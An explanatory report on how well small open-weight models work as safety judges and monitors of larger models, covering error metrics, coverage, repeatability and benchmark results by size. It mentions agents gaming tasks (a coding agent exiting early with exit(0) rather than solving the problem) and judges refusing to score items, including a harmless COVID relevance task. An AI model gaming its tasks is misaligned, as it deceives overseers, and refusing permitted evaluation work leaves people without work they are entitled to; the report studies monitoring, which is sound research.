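# Small open-weight models as safety judges of larger models, and the effect of size on their steerability

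## What a safety judge does and how it is measured

A safety judge is a language model that reads a request, an answer or the record of an AI agent's actions and returns a verdict, such as "safe" or "unsafe". Developers and researchers use safety judges because language models write far more than people can check. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) describe human experts as the gold standard for assessing model outputs, but too expensive and slow.

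A safety judge is often weaker than the model it checks, called the judged model. Many people who need a judge would like to use a small open-weight model, which here means one with about 7 to 70 billion parameters that anyone can download and run on their own hardware. The judged model may be the strongest system that a large company sells. Whether a small model can judge it reliably depends partly on what "reliably" means, and researchers use the word in several ways.

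### What goes in and what comes out

A judge is a model plus a prompt. Biskupski and Kleber count each pairing as a separate judge, which is sensible because the same model can return different verdicts when its prompt changes. The prompt normally contains a safety policy (written rules for what counts as unsafe), the user's request, the judged model's answer and the required format for the verdict. Biskupski and Kleber asked for a label such as "harmful" or "not_harmful" and an explanation, both in JSON, a text format that programs can read. Other researchers ask for a grade. *IndicSafeEval* (2026), a test of whether persuasive requests in Hindi, Bengali and other languages get models to break their rules, gives the judge the policy, the request and the answer and asks for a score on a five-point scale.

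That judge scores a safety test after the fact, so slowness is only an inconvenience. A company can also place a judge between the user and a live product, where it has to block bad requests or answers within the time a user will wait. A judge can also watch an agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps, and is then usually called a monitor. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the monitor a task and the solution or trajectory (the record of steps) that a model produced, and asks whether it contains misbehaviour. This covers much besides dangerous answers to dangerous questions. For example, a coding agent may end the program early with `exit(0)` instead of solving the problem, or a model may switch from a right answer to a wrong one because the prompt hinted at the wrong one.

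Either a general model or a guard model can serve as a safety judge. A general model is trained to converse and follow instructions, so a user can make it a judge by writing a judging prompt and change its rules by editing that prompt. A guard model is trained further to classify content as safe or unsafe. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) describes, for example, how NVIDIA built its Nemotron safety guard by training Meta's general Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters (8B) on a partly synthetic, multilingual set of safe and unsafe prompts and responses. Guard models tend to require a fixed verdict format. Llama Guard 3 outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and ShieldGemma outputs yes or no, so Biskupski and Kleber had to adapt their prompt to request those labels.

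### Why people want a small open model for this

Cost is the first consideration because a filter or monitor has to process everything the judged model produces, which multiplies any difference in price. *Qwen3.8 27B*, a page by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares models, lists median prices of $0.04 per million tokens read and $0.15 per million tokens written for open-weight models of similar size (a token is a word or a piece of one). At those rates, reading ten thousand answers of a thousand tokens each costs about forty cents.

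Speed matters for the same reason. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) treats the largest models as impractical judges in agent pipelines because of throughput and latency. *SLMJury* (2026), which tests 16 judges with 0.6B to 14B parameters, lists cost, latency and opacity as drawbacks of large judges. But a small model can also be slow. In *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, Willison (2026) describes waiting 21 minutes for a single drawing because the model, at its default setting, first wrote 22,276 tokens of reasoning.

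Open models also give users more control. A provider can change or withdraw a hosted model without telling customers, whereas a downloaded model stays the same, so its measured error rate still applies later if the traffic has not changed. *aipsy-judge* (2026), a study of judges for the psychological safety of chatbots, gives this as a reason to consider open models, along with the ability to run them locally, which keeps users' conversations from going to an outside company. Hosted models can also be unusable for safety work because of the provider's content filters. Biskupski and Kleber had to drop three OpenAI models from their comparison because these filters blocked the harmful-looking material the models were supposed to judge.

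An open model also lets outsiders check a product without relying on its developer. A company that grades its own model with another of its models has a conflict of interest, and the two may share training data and blind spots. An open judge is still hardly independent if it comes from the product's developer, as when a model from Alibaba's Qwen family judges a Qwen product.

Whether a model fits on one's own hardware depends on how much memory its parameters take up. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model writes. Developers commonly store each one in 16 bits, or two bytes, so a model with 27 billion parameters (27B) takes up about 54 gigabytes. Quantisation rounds the parameters so that they can be stored in fewer bits. At 4 bits each, the same model would need 13.5 gigabytes in theory, but the "4-bit" file that Willison ran on a laptop was 17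 gigabytes because such formats keep some parts at higher precision. The rounding slightly changes the model's internal scores, which can reverse a close verdict.

### How much stronger the judged model is

A company sells the best model it can build and checks it with one cheap enough to run on everything, which creates a capability gap (a difference in general ability between the judged model and the judge). Part of this gap arises because open models trail closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared publicly available models on 3 December 2026, using an index that puts models from different years on one scale. Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337, a level that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Epoch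 AI, a research group with its own index, found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026, and its *Open-weight models* records an October 2025 estimate of about three months.

Open models lag further behind on some subjects. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the best open model six to seven months behind on cybersecurity tasks, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a lag of four to seven months for an earlier version of the same model. *How far behind are open models?* puts the gap at roughly four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, which suggests that public scores somewhat overstate open models' relative performance.

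All of these figures describe the largest open models, and Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, more than fifteen times the upper limit of "small" in this report. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models that fit on a single gaming graphics card matched the best closed models from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real lag may be longer because developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks. The best small models have improved a good deal since then, but a small judge will usually be considerably less capable than the model it judges. The gap can be even wider inside a laboratory, where staff may have stronger models than the public does.

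### Counting the errors

A judge can make two kinds of mistake. It can pass an unsafe case, or it can flag a safe one. Yang and colleagues define a rate for each:

$$\text{miss rate} = \frac{\text{unsafe cases passed}}{\text{all unsafe cases}}, \qquad \text{false alarm rate} = \frac{\text{safe cases flagged}}{\text{all safe cases}}$$

Any miss could lead to harm, and false alarms block legitimate users or add to reviewers' workload. Flagging more readily reduces misses but increases false alarms, and flagging less readily does the opposite, so neither rate is very informative without the other.

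Many papers report other figures. Recall is one minus the miss rate. Precision is the share of the judge's flags that are correct. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two,

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}},$$

and it is high only when both are high. The trouble with precision, and so with F1, is that it depends on how common unsafe cases are, which is a fact about the traffic and not about the judge.

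Suppose a judged model produces 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are unsafe, and the judge has a miss rate of 30% and a false alarm rate of 10%. It catches 70 of the unsafe outputs. It also flags 990 of the 9,900 safe ones. A reviewer who opens all 1,060 flagged outputs will find that about 7% of the flags are right. Now give the same judge a test set in which half the cases are unsafe:

| | 1% unsafe | 50% unsafe |
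|---|---|---|
| Unsafe outputs caught | 70 of 100 | 3,500 of 5,000 |
| False alarms | 990 | 500 |
| Precision | 7% | 88% |
| F1 | 0.12 | 0.78 |

Safety benchmarks often resemble the right-hand column. Yang and colleagues pair each of their 1,505 misbehaving cases with a benign one, and Biskupski and Kleber also kept their labels roughly balanced. Balanced sets are good for estimating the two error rates but poor for predicting what a reviewer will face in live traffic, where unsafe outputs are presumably rare. If 1% of outputs were unsafe, the judge in the example would have to cut its false alarm rate from 10% to about 0.7%, without missing any more unsafe outputs, for half of its flags to be right.

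The same arithmetic distorts safety tests. This judge flags 10.6% of the outputs, so treating its flags as a measurement would overstate the rate of unsafe behaviour about tenfold. Accuracy is also misleading, because the judge is right on 89.8% of the 10,000 outputs, while a judge that passed everything would be right on 99%.

These calculations assume that every case has a verdict. Coverage is the share of cases for which the judge returns a verdict that a program can read. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Gemini 3 Flash returned usable verdicts on 245 of 300 items, a coverage of 82%. Small models can do much worse. In *aipsy-judge*, Llama 3.1 8B had a coverage of 22%. Leaving the unreadable cases out of the score makes a judge look better than it is. Suppose a judge has 80% coverage and a 30% miss rate on the readable cases, and the filter lets through every output without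 a readable verdict. If unreadable verdicts occur at random, the judge catches 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of unsafe outputs, so its true miss rate is 44%.

Flip rate is the share of cases in which the judge's verdict changes when the experimenter changes one thing and holds the rest fixed, so it can be measured without correct labels.

### What "reliable" can mean

Researchers most often measure a safety judge by its agreement with human labels, using error rates or F1. The labels vary in quality. One person labelled all 534 entries that Biskupski and Kleber used, while Yang and colleagues accepted a case as specification gaming (appearing to succeed at a task while violating its intent) only if two experts agreed. Agreement on one task also does not carry over to the next. In *SLMJury*, the 14B model Phi-4 was the best of the 16 judges at telling right answers from wrong ones, but only ninth at rating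 conversations. In *aipsy-judge*, Phi-4 returned clean, readable verdicts, but its recall on safety failures was 0.00.

Judges are also measured on repeatability, which is whether a judge returns the same verdict each time it is given the same input. Language models choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Researchers usually set it to 0, which removes most of the variation. Biskupski and Kleber measure the remaining variation with percent agreement between runs and with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance.

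A judge can more easily repeat its verdict on identical input than keep it when something irrelevant changes, for instance when the same dangerous instructions are phrased more politely or the judge is quantised. In these cases the flip rate, the share of verdicts that change, should be close to zero.

If a judge obeys the stated policy, replacing that policy should change its verdicts on exactly the cases where the old and new rules disagree, so a flip rate of zero would be a failure here. The judge's steerability is how far its verdicts move in the intended direction. The obstacle is the judge's prior, the idea of what is unsafe that it learned in training and applies unless the prompt overrides it. A judge whose prior happens to match the policy will agree very well with human labels without using the policy at all. An ordinary benchmark cannot distinguish this from obedience, so measuring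 obedience requires a second policy.

A judge that approves everything is perfectly repeatable and stable, so high scores on those two properties mean little unless the miss rate is also reported.

### Why size is hard to isolate

If a 70B model is a better judge than an 8B model from a different family or generation, size may be the reason, but so may differences in who trained the models, when, on what data and by what methods. Size is confounded with training in this comparison, so we can't tell which of these factors made the larger model better.

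Differences other than size can easily have a larger effect. In Epoch AI's data on models for a single graphics card, Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium, a 14B model from April 2024, scored 33% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Microsoft's Phi-4, released eight months later and about the same size, scored 57.5%. By comparison, Qwen3 32B scored about 7 points higher than Qwen3 14B, which is from the same family and generation. On Artificial Analysis' index, Qwen3.8 27B scores 52, while the median for comparable models is 9. These scores measure general ability rather than judging, but there is no obvious reason why judging would be different.

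Selection rules can also confound comparisons between small and large models. In their first round, Biskupski and Kleber required an F1 of 0.85 from small models and more than 0.9 from larger ones. They kept Qwen2.5 7B and discarded Gemma 2 27B and the even larger Mixtral 8x7B, but because the thresholds differed, this result doesn't show that the small model was the better judge.

It is better to compare sizes within a single family, such as the Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 32B in the same study. Family names can be misleading, because the smaller models called "DeepSeek-R1" include Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on material from its much larger R1. Parameter counts are ambiguous too, because some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Qwen3 30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion per token, so it counts as a 30B judge for memory and a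 3B judge for speed.

Researchers can also hold size fixed and vary the training. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* includes such a pair, OpenAI's general gpt-oss-20b and its safety-trained gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. Any difference in how the two judge safety cannot come from the number of parameters.

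## How agreement with human labels changes with judge size

Larger judges usually agree with human labels more often than smaller ones, but the gain shrinks as models grow, and a newer or better-trained small model can beat an older large one. In March 2026, Biskupski and Kleber published one of the widest comparisons, covering 37 general models. Thirty are open models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters, and seven are closed models from OpenAI and Google.

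### The 37-model comparison

The 534 cases cover eight tasks. Six ask whether an answer contains something unwanted: harmful behaviour (113 cases), illegal activity (86), damage to a brand (75), personal information (58), malicious code or phishing text (50), or the result of a successful jailbreak (34), which is a prompt that gets a model to break its rules. The other two ask whether two short statements mean the same thing (50) and whether an answer is true according to a reference (68). These two have nothing to do with safety, but they make up more than a fifth of the cases and are included in the overall scores, which average all eight tasks. Most of the answers came from models such as Dolphin 3 8B, DeepSeek-R1 7B and GPT-3.5, which means many judges were at least as capable as the models they judged.

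Biskupski and Kleber wrote five types of prompt. The first describes the task and asks for an explanation followed by a verdict. The second is the same but asks for the verdict first. The third adds detailed rules, for example that a well-meant answer is still harmful if someone could misuse the information in it. The fourth, which they call "chain of thought", adds only two worked examples to those rules. The fifth tells the judge to write its own answer to the user's question and compare it with the answer being judged.

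The models then went through elimination rounds. In the first, each judged 15 harmless-looking brand cases and had to produce valid JSON at least 90% of the time. Seven models failed, all with 3 billion parameters or fewer. Gemini 1.5 Pro also made formatting mistakes, but Biskupski and Kleber did not want to lose such a strong model so early, so they changed their software to tolerate them, which they did not do for the small models.

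The second round measured correctness on about 30 cases per task, averaging F1 across the five prompts. The pass mark was 0.85 for models up to 9B and 0.9 for the rest. Of the models up to 8B, only Qwen2.5 7B passed. Gemma 2 27B, Mixtral 8x7B and DeepSeek-R1 14B failed. Phi-4 14B, SLMJury's best judge of right and wrong answers, was excluded because it was very slow and no more accurate than similar models. Twelve models reached the full test: Qwen2.5 at 7B, 14B and 32B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral NeMo 12B, Mistral Small 24B, QwQ 32B, Llama 3.3 70B and four closed models.

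GPT-4o scored best, with an F1 of 0.96 on the prompt with worked examples. A machine-written online summary of Biskupski and Kleber gives these figures for some of the others, not all with the same prompt:

| Judge | F1 |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.87 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.92–0.94 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.94 |
| QwQ 32B | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o | 0.96 |

With 534 cases, an accuracy of 95% has a margin of error of about two percentage points, and F1 has a similar margin when the labels are balanced. The test is too small to reliably distinguish 0.94 from 0.96, but the gap between the 7B and 32B judges is much larger than the margin.

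Qwen2.5 14B is the clearest exception to the size trend, roughly matching models more than twice as large. Gemma 2 9B also lasted more rounds than Gemma 2 27B, but it had the lower pass mark. Qwen2.5 7B kept its place because of that lower mark, if it scored close to 0.87 in that round.

Size also affected which prompt worked best. Models of 32B and above, and Qwen2.5 14B, did better when the prompt included the rules and worked examples. The other small models did better with the basic prompt or the rules alone, as did GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Biskupski and Kleber suggest that small models have trouble taking in long instructions. With the long prompt, open models up to 32B also returned correctly formatted verdicts only 74–85% of the time on the jailbreak cases, which contain two questions and two answers each.

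Llama 3.3 70B sometimes refused to judge harmful material, most often with the basic prompt, and GPT-4o and Gemini occasionally did the same. Biskupski and Kleber weight each task's F1 by the number of usable outputs, so a refusal mostly drops out of the average instead of counting as a mistake. This is a serious omission if the judge is used as a filter, because a judge is most likely to refuse the cases that look most dangerous.

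The researchers also read the explanations of three judges. Up to 98% of those from GPT-4o and QwQ were good, compared with 80–86% from Qwen2.5 7B. In one case, a user had asked how to steal art from museums, and the judged model had replied only that this was illegal and risky. Qwen2.5 7B correctly returned "not_illegal", but its explanation wrongly claimed that the answer could help someone identify valuable works. This verdict still counts as correct in an F1 score, which doesn't take the explanation into account.

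Models scored worse on average after reviewing their own verdicts. Biskupski and Kleber gave six models their earlier verdicts and explanations, with no new information, and told them to correct any errors. The average score fell by only 0.01 for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. According to the same online summary, it fell from 0.87 to 0.59 for Qwen2.5 7B and from 0.90 to 0.72 for Gemma 2 9B, so the small models must have overturned many correct verdicts.

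Biskupski and Kleber tested four guard models and Prometheus 2 7B, a model trained to grade answers against custom criteria. All five had a lower average than Qwen2.5 7B with the basic prompt. However, Granite 3 Guardian 8B beat Qwen on four of the six categories of unwanted content, which suggests that training helps on the kinds of harm it covers. Llama Guard 3 8B did badly on brand damage. ShieldGemma performed about as well as guessing at both 9B and 27B, so tripling its size didn't make up for the mismatch between its training and the task. The test was hard for guard models because it replaced their usual instructions and included categories they were never meant to detect.

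### Why repeatability is not accuracy

Biskupski and Kleber ran each of the twelve finalists five times on every case, using three prompts at temperature 0. Agreement between runs was at least 95.54% for every model and prompt. Smaller models were often slightly more consistent, and Gemma 2 9B repeated its verdicts more reliably than GPT-4o or Llama 3.3 70B. Biskupski and Kleber suggest that fewer parameters leave less room for variation, or that large models remain more random at low temperatures, but tested neither idea.

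*JudgeSense* (2026) found the opposite pattern with three Qwen3 judges on four non-safety tasks. The 8B model's agreement with itself fell below 90% on two tasks, the 14B model's on one and the 32B model's on none. So it is doubtful that small judges are more repeatable in general.

Repeatability is weak evidence of accuracy in any case. When two runs return different verdicts on the same case, one of them must be wrong. If they differ on a share $d$ of cases, the average error rate is at least

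$$\frac{d}{2}.$$

An agreement of 95.54% therefore implies an error rate of at least 2.2%, but it sets no upper limit, because a judge that misclassifies a certain kind of threat the same way every time will still agree with itself perfectly.

Repeating identical input is also an easy test of consistency. In Biskupski and Kleber's repeated runs, Qwen2.5 7B returned the same verdict more than 95% of the time, but it was much less consistent when the order of the answers changed. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) asked judges which of two answers was better, then swapped the order and asked again. In its harder set, one capable model wrote all the answers, so the differences were small. Qwen2.5 7B contradicted itself on 84% of the safety pairs in that set, where a judge that always chose the first answer would contradict itself on 100%.

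Larger judges did not reliably contradict themselves less. The smaller Qwen2.5 3B contradicted itself on 65% of the same safety pairs. Among newer models, the figures were 35% for Qwen3 4B, 38% for Qwen3 30B-A3B and 27% for Qwen3 235B-A22B. These three rates fall as the number of parameters used per token rises, which is about 4, 3 and 22 billion respectively.

### Very small judges and the value of reasoning

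Very few of the smallest models got through Biskupski and Kleber's first two rounds, so another study is more informative about them. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen3 at 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B on RewardBench. Each item contains a request, a better answer and a worse one, and the judge has to pick the better one. Guessing would score about 50%. They showed every pair in both orders, so that a preference for the first or second position would not raise the score.

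Qwen3 can either answer immediately or write out its reasoning first. They tried both modes, as well as several ways of improving the prompt for the immediate mode. These are the results on the safety pairs, with computing cost relative to the plain prompt:

| Method | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 47.8% | 71.6% | 84.2% | 1 |
| Reasoning | 48.1% | 71.7% | 87.7% | 1.3–1.5 |
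| Safety rubric | 44.0% | 84.5% | 95.3% | 1.2–1.3 |
| Seven solved examples | 58.0% | 79.8% | 91.7% | 7.5–8.5 |

The 0.6B model does no better than chance with three of the four methods. *JudgeProfile* (2026) found a similar failure in small models from a later generation. Qwen3.5 0.8B and 2B chose the second answer about 80% of the time, regardless of which answer came second.

Averaged over all four parts of RewardBench, reasoning raised the 4B model's accuracy by 10.5 points for 1.8 times the computation. That is a large gain for the added computation, but nearly all of it came from the parts on difficult conversations and on reasoning. On safety, reasoning added 0.3, 0.1 and 3.5 points, from the smallest model to the largest. Similarly, in the 37-model study, the reasoning model QwQ 32B and Qwen2.5 32B both had an F1 of 0.94. The computation figures count arithmetic operations rather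 than time. A model reads a prompt quickly but writes its reasoning one token at a time, so a user may notice a larger delay than these ratios suggest.

The rubric improved safety judging far more and used less compute. It describes a proper refusal, penalises answers that hedge or repeat harmful content, and says not to reward refusals of harmless requests. Jayarao and colleagues attribute its success to the fact that safety judging mostly involves applying specific rules. The rubric may also have helped by describing how the human labellers had decided such cases, since the researchers wrote a separate rubric for each subset of the benchmark. A company with its own policy would have to describe it equally well, and the gain might be smaller. The rubric also lowered the 0.6B model's score, so a judge needs some minimum ability before better rules can help it.

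### Several sizes of one family

Other researchers have tested larger judges on the same safety pairs and on RM-Bench, which checks whether judges notice small differences in content and ignore style. *R3* (Anugraha, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports results for Qwen3 models not trained as judges and for models trained as judges with either its own method, R3, or an earlier one, RM-R1. The Llama scores in the table come from *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025). All figures are accuracy on the safety part.

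| Judge | Benchmark | 4B | 7–8B | 14B | 32B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, untrained | RewardBench | 83.8 | 82.7 | 87.7 | | |
| Qwen3, untrained | RM-Bench | 85.6 | 84.8 | 91.0 | | |
| Qwen3 with R3 | RewardBench | 85.8 | 86.3 | 88.4 | | |
| Qwen3 with R3 | RM-Bench | 86.9 | 87.6 | 89.5 | | |
| Qwen2.5 with RM-R1 | RewardBench | | 85.2 | 86.9 | 91.9 | |
| Qwen2.5 with RM-R1 | RM-Bench | | 92.6 | 93.6 | 93.9 | |
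| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen with RM-R1 | RewardBench | | 78.4 | 89.3 | 91.1 | |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen with RM-R1 | RM-Bench | | 85.3 | 94.1 | 95.4 | |
| Llama 3.1, untrained | RewardBench | | 64.0 | | | 82.8 |

RewardBench has 740 safety pairs, according to *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025). At 85% accuracy, sampling error alone is about 2.6 points in either direction, so the small drop from Qwen3 4B to 8B is probably noise, but the five-point rise from 8B to 14B probably isn't.

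Together with the results for the very small models, these numbers give a rough curve for the Qwen3 family, with gains starting to flatten at around 4B. Agreement rises by about 24 points from 0.6B to 1.7B and about 13 from 1.7B to 4B. The gain from 4B to 14B is about four points on RewardBench, and the gain from 14B to 32B is two to five.

Accuracy somewhat exaggerates how much the gains from size level off, because high scores have less room to rise. For Qwen2.5 with RM-R1, going from 14B to 32B cuts the error rate on RewardBench by more than a third, from 13.1% to 8.1%, which could matter a great deal in a filter. On RM-Bench, the same step cuts it only from 6.4% to 6.1%.

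Very large models don't clearly do better than this. In Anugraha and colleagues' RewardBench results, the full DeepSeek-R1 scored 86.9% on safety, slightly below Qwen3 14B, a model dozens of times smaller. GPT-5 mini scored 92.0%, about level with the best 32B judge. *Agent-RewardBench* (2025), which tests judges of agents that work with images as well as text, also found that stronger models were not reliably better at judging safety. One strong model averaged 37.7% on safety. On perception and planning, however, Qwen2-VL 72B clearly beat the 7B version.

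The size at which agreement levels off also depends on the model family. Llama 3.1 gained almost 19 points between 8B and 70B, but it started so low that its 70B version still scored below the untrained Qwen3 4B. The two results come from different test set-ups, which can affect scores. Qwen3 4B, for example, scored 83.8% in Anugraha and colleagues' test and 87.7% with reasoning in Jayarao and colleagues'. Still, the comparison suggests that a year's progress can raise agreement more than a seventeenfold increase in size. On the whole of RewardBench 2, a harder successor with more answers to choose from, *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) reports 87% for Qwen3 32B and 83% for the larger Llama 3.3 70B.

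*Apertus 1.5* (2026) provides a more recent example. The developers of these open models had been using Qwen3 235B as a judge, which needed four linked servers, and they looked for a replacement that would fit on one. Qwen3.6 27B matched or beat it overall on three benchmarks, but scored 91.8% on the safety part of RewardBench 2, compared with 94.7% for the larger model. However, the prompt asked the judges to rate helpfulness, and a prompt about safety might have widened or narrowed the gap.

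Training can outweigh all these effects. In *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, a Qwen2.5 7B model trained as a judge scored 88.0% on RewardBench's safety pairs, five points more than the Llama 70B without judge training. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) found that choosing a different starting model of similar size could change RewardBench results by up to about 14%.

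Training can also make a judge worse at assessing safety. *VERA* (2026) describes Qwen3-based judges that scored 81.4% at 8B and 81.1% at 14B on the safety part of RewardBench 2. Further training on general preferences, with no safety objective, cut these scores to 50.4% and 57.3%. The average over the whole benchmark fell by less than two points at 8B and rose slightly at 14B, so anyone choosing a judge by its overall score would have missed the loss.

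These benchmarks all test whether a judge can pick the better answer, whereas a safety judge usually sees one answer and must decide whether it is acceptable. A judge can rank two answers correctly and still pass both when one is unsafe. Feng and colleagues checked whether judges ranked answers the same way when scoring them one at a time as when comparing them directly. On the easier safety pairs, the two methods agreed only 36% of the time for Qwen3 4B and 38% for Qwen3 235B. Some of the disagreement may come from ties, since a judge can easily give two safe answers the same score. Even so, pairwise accuracy is a poor substitute for the miss and false alarm rates, which these benchmarks don't report.

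### Whether the labels could show further gains

The untrained Qwen3 models from 4B to 14B scored 83–88% on RewardBench. Errors or personal judgement in human labels can make scores level off even when judges keep improving, but they are not what limits these models, since the safety rubric raised the 4B model to 95.3% on the same pairs. The untrained models seem to lack enough information about the rules behind the labels.

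Closer to the top, the labels themselves become a problem. For *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people labelled the same 1,050 pairs of requests and answers. They agreed on 92.57% of them, but most of the answers were harmless, which makes agreement easy. One person marked 161 as harmful and the other 103. From these totals one can work out that they agreed on only 93 harmful answers. Measured against the first person's labels, the second person would have these scores:

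$$\text{miss rate} = \frac{161-93}{161} \approx 42\%, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times 93}{161+103} \approx 0.70$$

The judge model marked 163 answers as harmful, and its labels were closer to the first person's than the second person's were. Scored against the first person, the model would look better than a human, but this could simply mean that it and the first person had similar thresholds for calling an answer harmful.

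Chance agreement also makes raw percentages hard to compare between benchmarks. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), GPT-5.4 matched the human choice in 83.6% of cases on MT-Bench, a set of general conversations, and in 94.0% on RewardBench. The gap is far wider in Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.457 on MT-Bench and 0.879 on RewardBench.

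Biskupski and Kleber's labels came from one annotator, so we don't know how often a second person would have agreed with them. An F1 of 0.96 leaves roughly 20 disputed cases out of 534. Biskupski and Kleber read explanations by GPT-4o and QwQ and found that the few poor ones came from a different interpretation of the task and were not necessarily wrong. Some of the remaining errors may therefore be reasonable disagreements, which a better judge would not remove. Having several people label each case helps. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), which compares a larger and a smaller judge from each of five families, has three annotators per pair.

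Similar limits appear outside safety. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared how 54 models and three human annotators judged general answers. The annotators agreed with one another at an average kappa of 0.801, while Gemma 3 27B reached 0.812 with them and Llama 3.1 405B reached 0.790. Once judges agree with people about as well as people agree with each other, agreement can no longer show whether the larger judge is better.

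Larger judges may not help with some errors. In *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), two annotators labelled answers using a standard list of hazards, and the judge under test confidently passed ten of the answers they considered harmful. OpenAI's open gpt-oss model caught one of the ten. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, both far more capable, caught only that same one. Either all three models overlook the same kinds of harm, or the annotators applied a stricter standard than the prompt conveyed. The second explanation is hard to rule out because the annotators disagreed on 29 labels in the study, and the final labels follow one of them in those cases.

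## Following the judging instructions

A model can recognise harm and still be a poor judge because it doesn't follow the judging prompt. The judge has to return a verdict that a program can read, decide by the criteria in the prompt, and judge the answer rather than refuse the task or respond to the user's request.

A model can meet one of these demands and fail another. In Biskupski and Kleber's tests, Qwen2.5 14B and other models returned the verdict "somewhat_similar" when the prompt allowed only "similar" and "not_similar", while Llama 3.3 70B sometimes refused to judge. The prompt that told judges to write their own answer first generally gave worse and less consistent results than the prompts with detailed rules, so answering a request may interfere with judging it.

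### What missing verdicts do to the miss rate

Correcting a miss rate for unreadable verdicts is easy if they occur at random, but refusals probably cluster among the unsafe cases. Suppose a judge reads 1,000 answers, 200 of them unsafe. It returns a readable verdict on 760 of the 800 safe answers, but on only 120 of the 200 unsafe ones. Among the readable verdicts, it passes 12 unsafe answers and flags 38 safe ones. Its error rates depend on what happens to the 120 answers without a verdict:

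| Treatment of answers without a verdict | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher leaves them out | 12/120 = 10% | 38/760 = 5% |
| The filter lets them through | 92/200 = 46% | 38/800 ≈ 5% |
| The filter blocks them | 12/200 = 6% | 78/800 ≈ 10% |

For a filter that lets them through, the miss rate is

$$1 - c_u(1 - m),$$

where $c_u$ is the coverage on unsafe cases and $m$ is the miss rate among readable verdicts. Here that is 1 − 0.6 × 0.9 = 46%. The judge's overall coverage is 88%, and someone who put that figure into the formula would get 21%, less than half the true rate. So coverage has to be measured on the unsafe cases separately. Blocking everything without a verdict solves the problem of misses, but in this example it doubles the false alarms.

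*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on safety training for a Portuguese-language model, describes using Claude to score answers to six safety questions. Claude refused to score any answer to two of the questions, and the software averaged the other four without reporting the omission. The researchers now print the number of scored items beside each average and count the judge's refusals separately.

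Judges sometimes refuse even when the topic isn't dangerous. In *JudgeSense*, Claude Sonnet had to choose which of two passages was more relevant to a COVID-19 topic. It declined 24.7% of these items and returned malformed output on another 22.4%. *JudgeSense* records no refusals by the open models, but it counts a refusal only when the provider's system flags it, so a refusal that an open model wrote out could appear as malformed output.

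The malformed outputs give some idea of how size matters. These are the percentages for six open judges on the study's four tasks:

| Judge | Factuality | Coherence | Relevance | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 8.2 | 11.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.6 | 0.0 | 2.8 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 11.4 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 3.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
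| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.8 | 0.4 |

Within the Qwen3 family, larger models clearly make fewer formatting errors, but this pattern does not hold across families and generations. Llama 3 8B did about as well as Qwen3 32B, and the much newer Qwen3.8 27B did worst on factuality, the simplest task, which asks only for "yes" or "no". This may be because every judge had a limit of 1,024 tokens, and a model that reasons at length can run out before it reaches a verdict.

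### Clean output that catches nothing

*aipsy-judge* shows that a readable verdict guarantees little. Michael and Anastasia Keeman collected 3,000 messages for the paper. GPT-5, Claude and Gemini models had written them in conversations about mental health, companionship and coaching. A judge had to write out its reasoning and then produce JSON with scores from 0 to 5 on six aspects, such as how well the message handled a crisis and whether it encouraged the user to become dependent on the chatbot. It also had to indicate whether the user was in crisis. A score below a set threshold counted as a safety failure.

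The Keemans tried seven open models as judges, using the same prompt, number of retries and parsing software as for three closed judges. Three models could not keep to the format, with coverage of 22% for Llama 3.1 8B, 47% for Mistral NeMo and 56% for Gemma 2 9B. Another three followed the format but gave nearly every message a 4 or 5. Qwen3 14B caught 2% of the failures that the closed judges' average score identified, and Qwen3 8B and Phi-4 had a recall of 0.00. In one message, the assistant told the user "come talk to me whenever" and "you're never a burden". All three closed judges scored it 0 or 1 for encouraging dependence, while Qwen3 14B gave it a 5.

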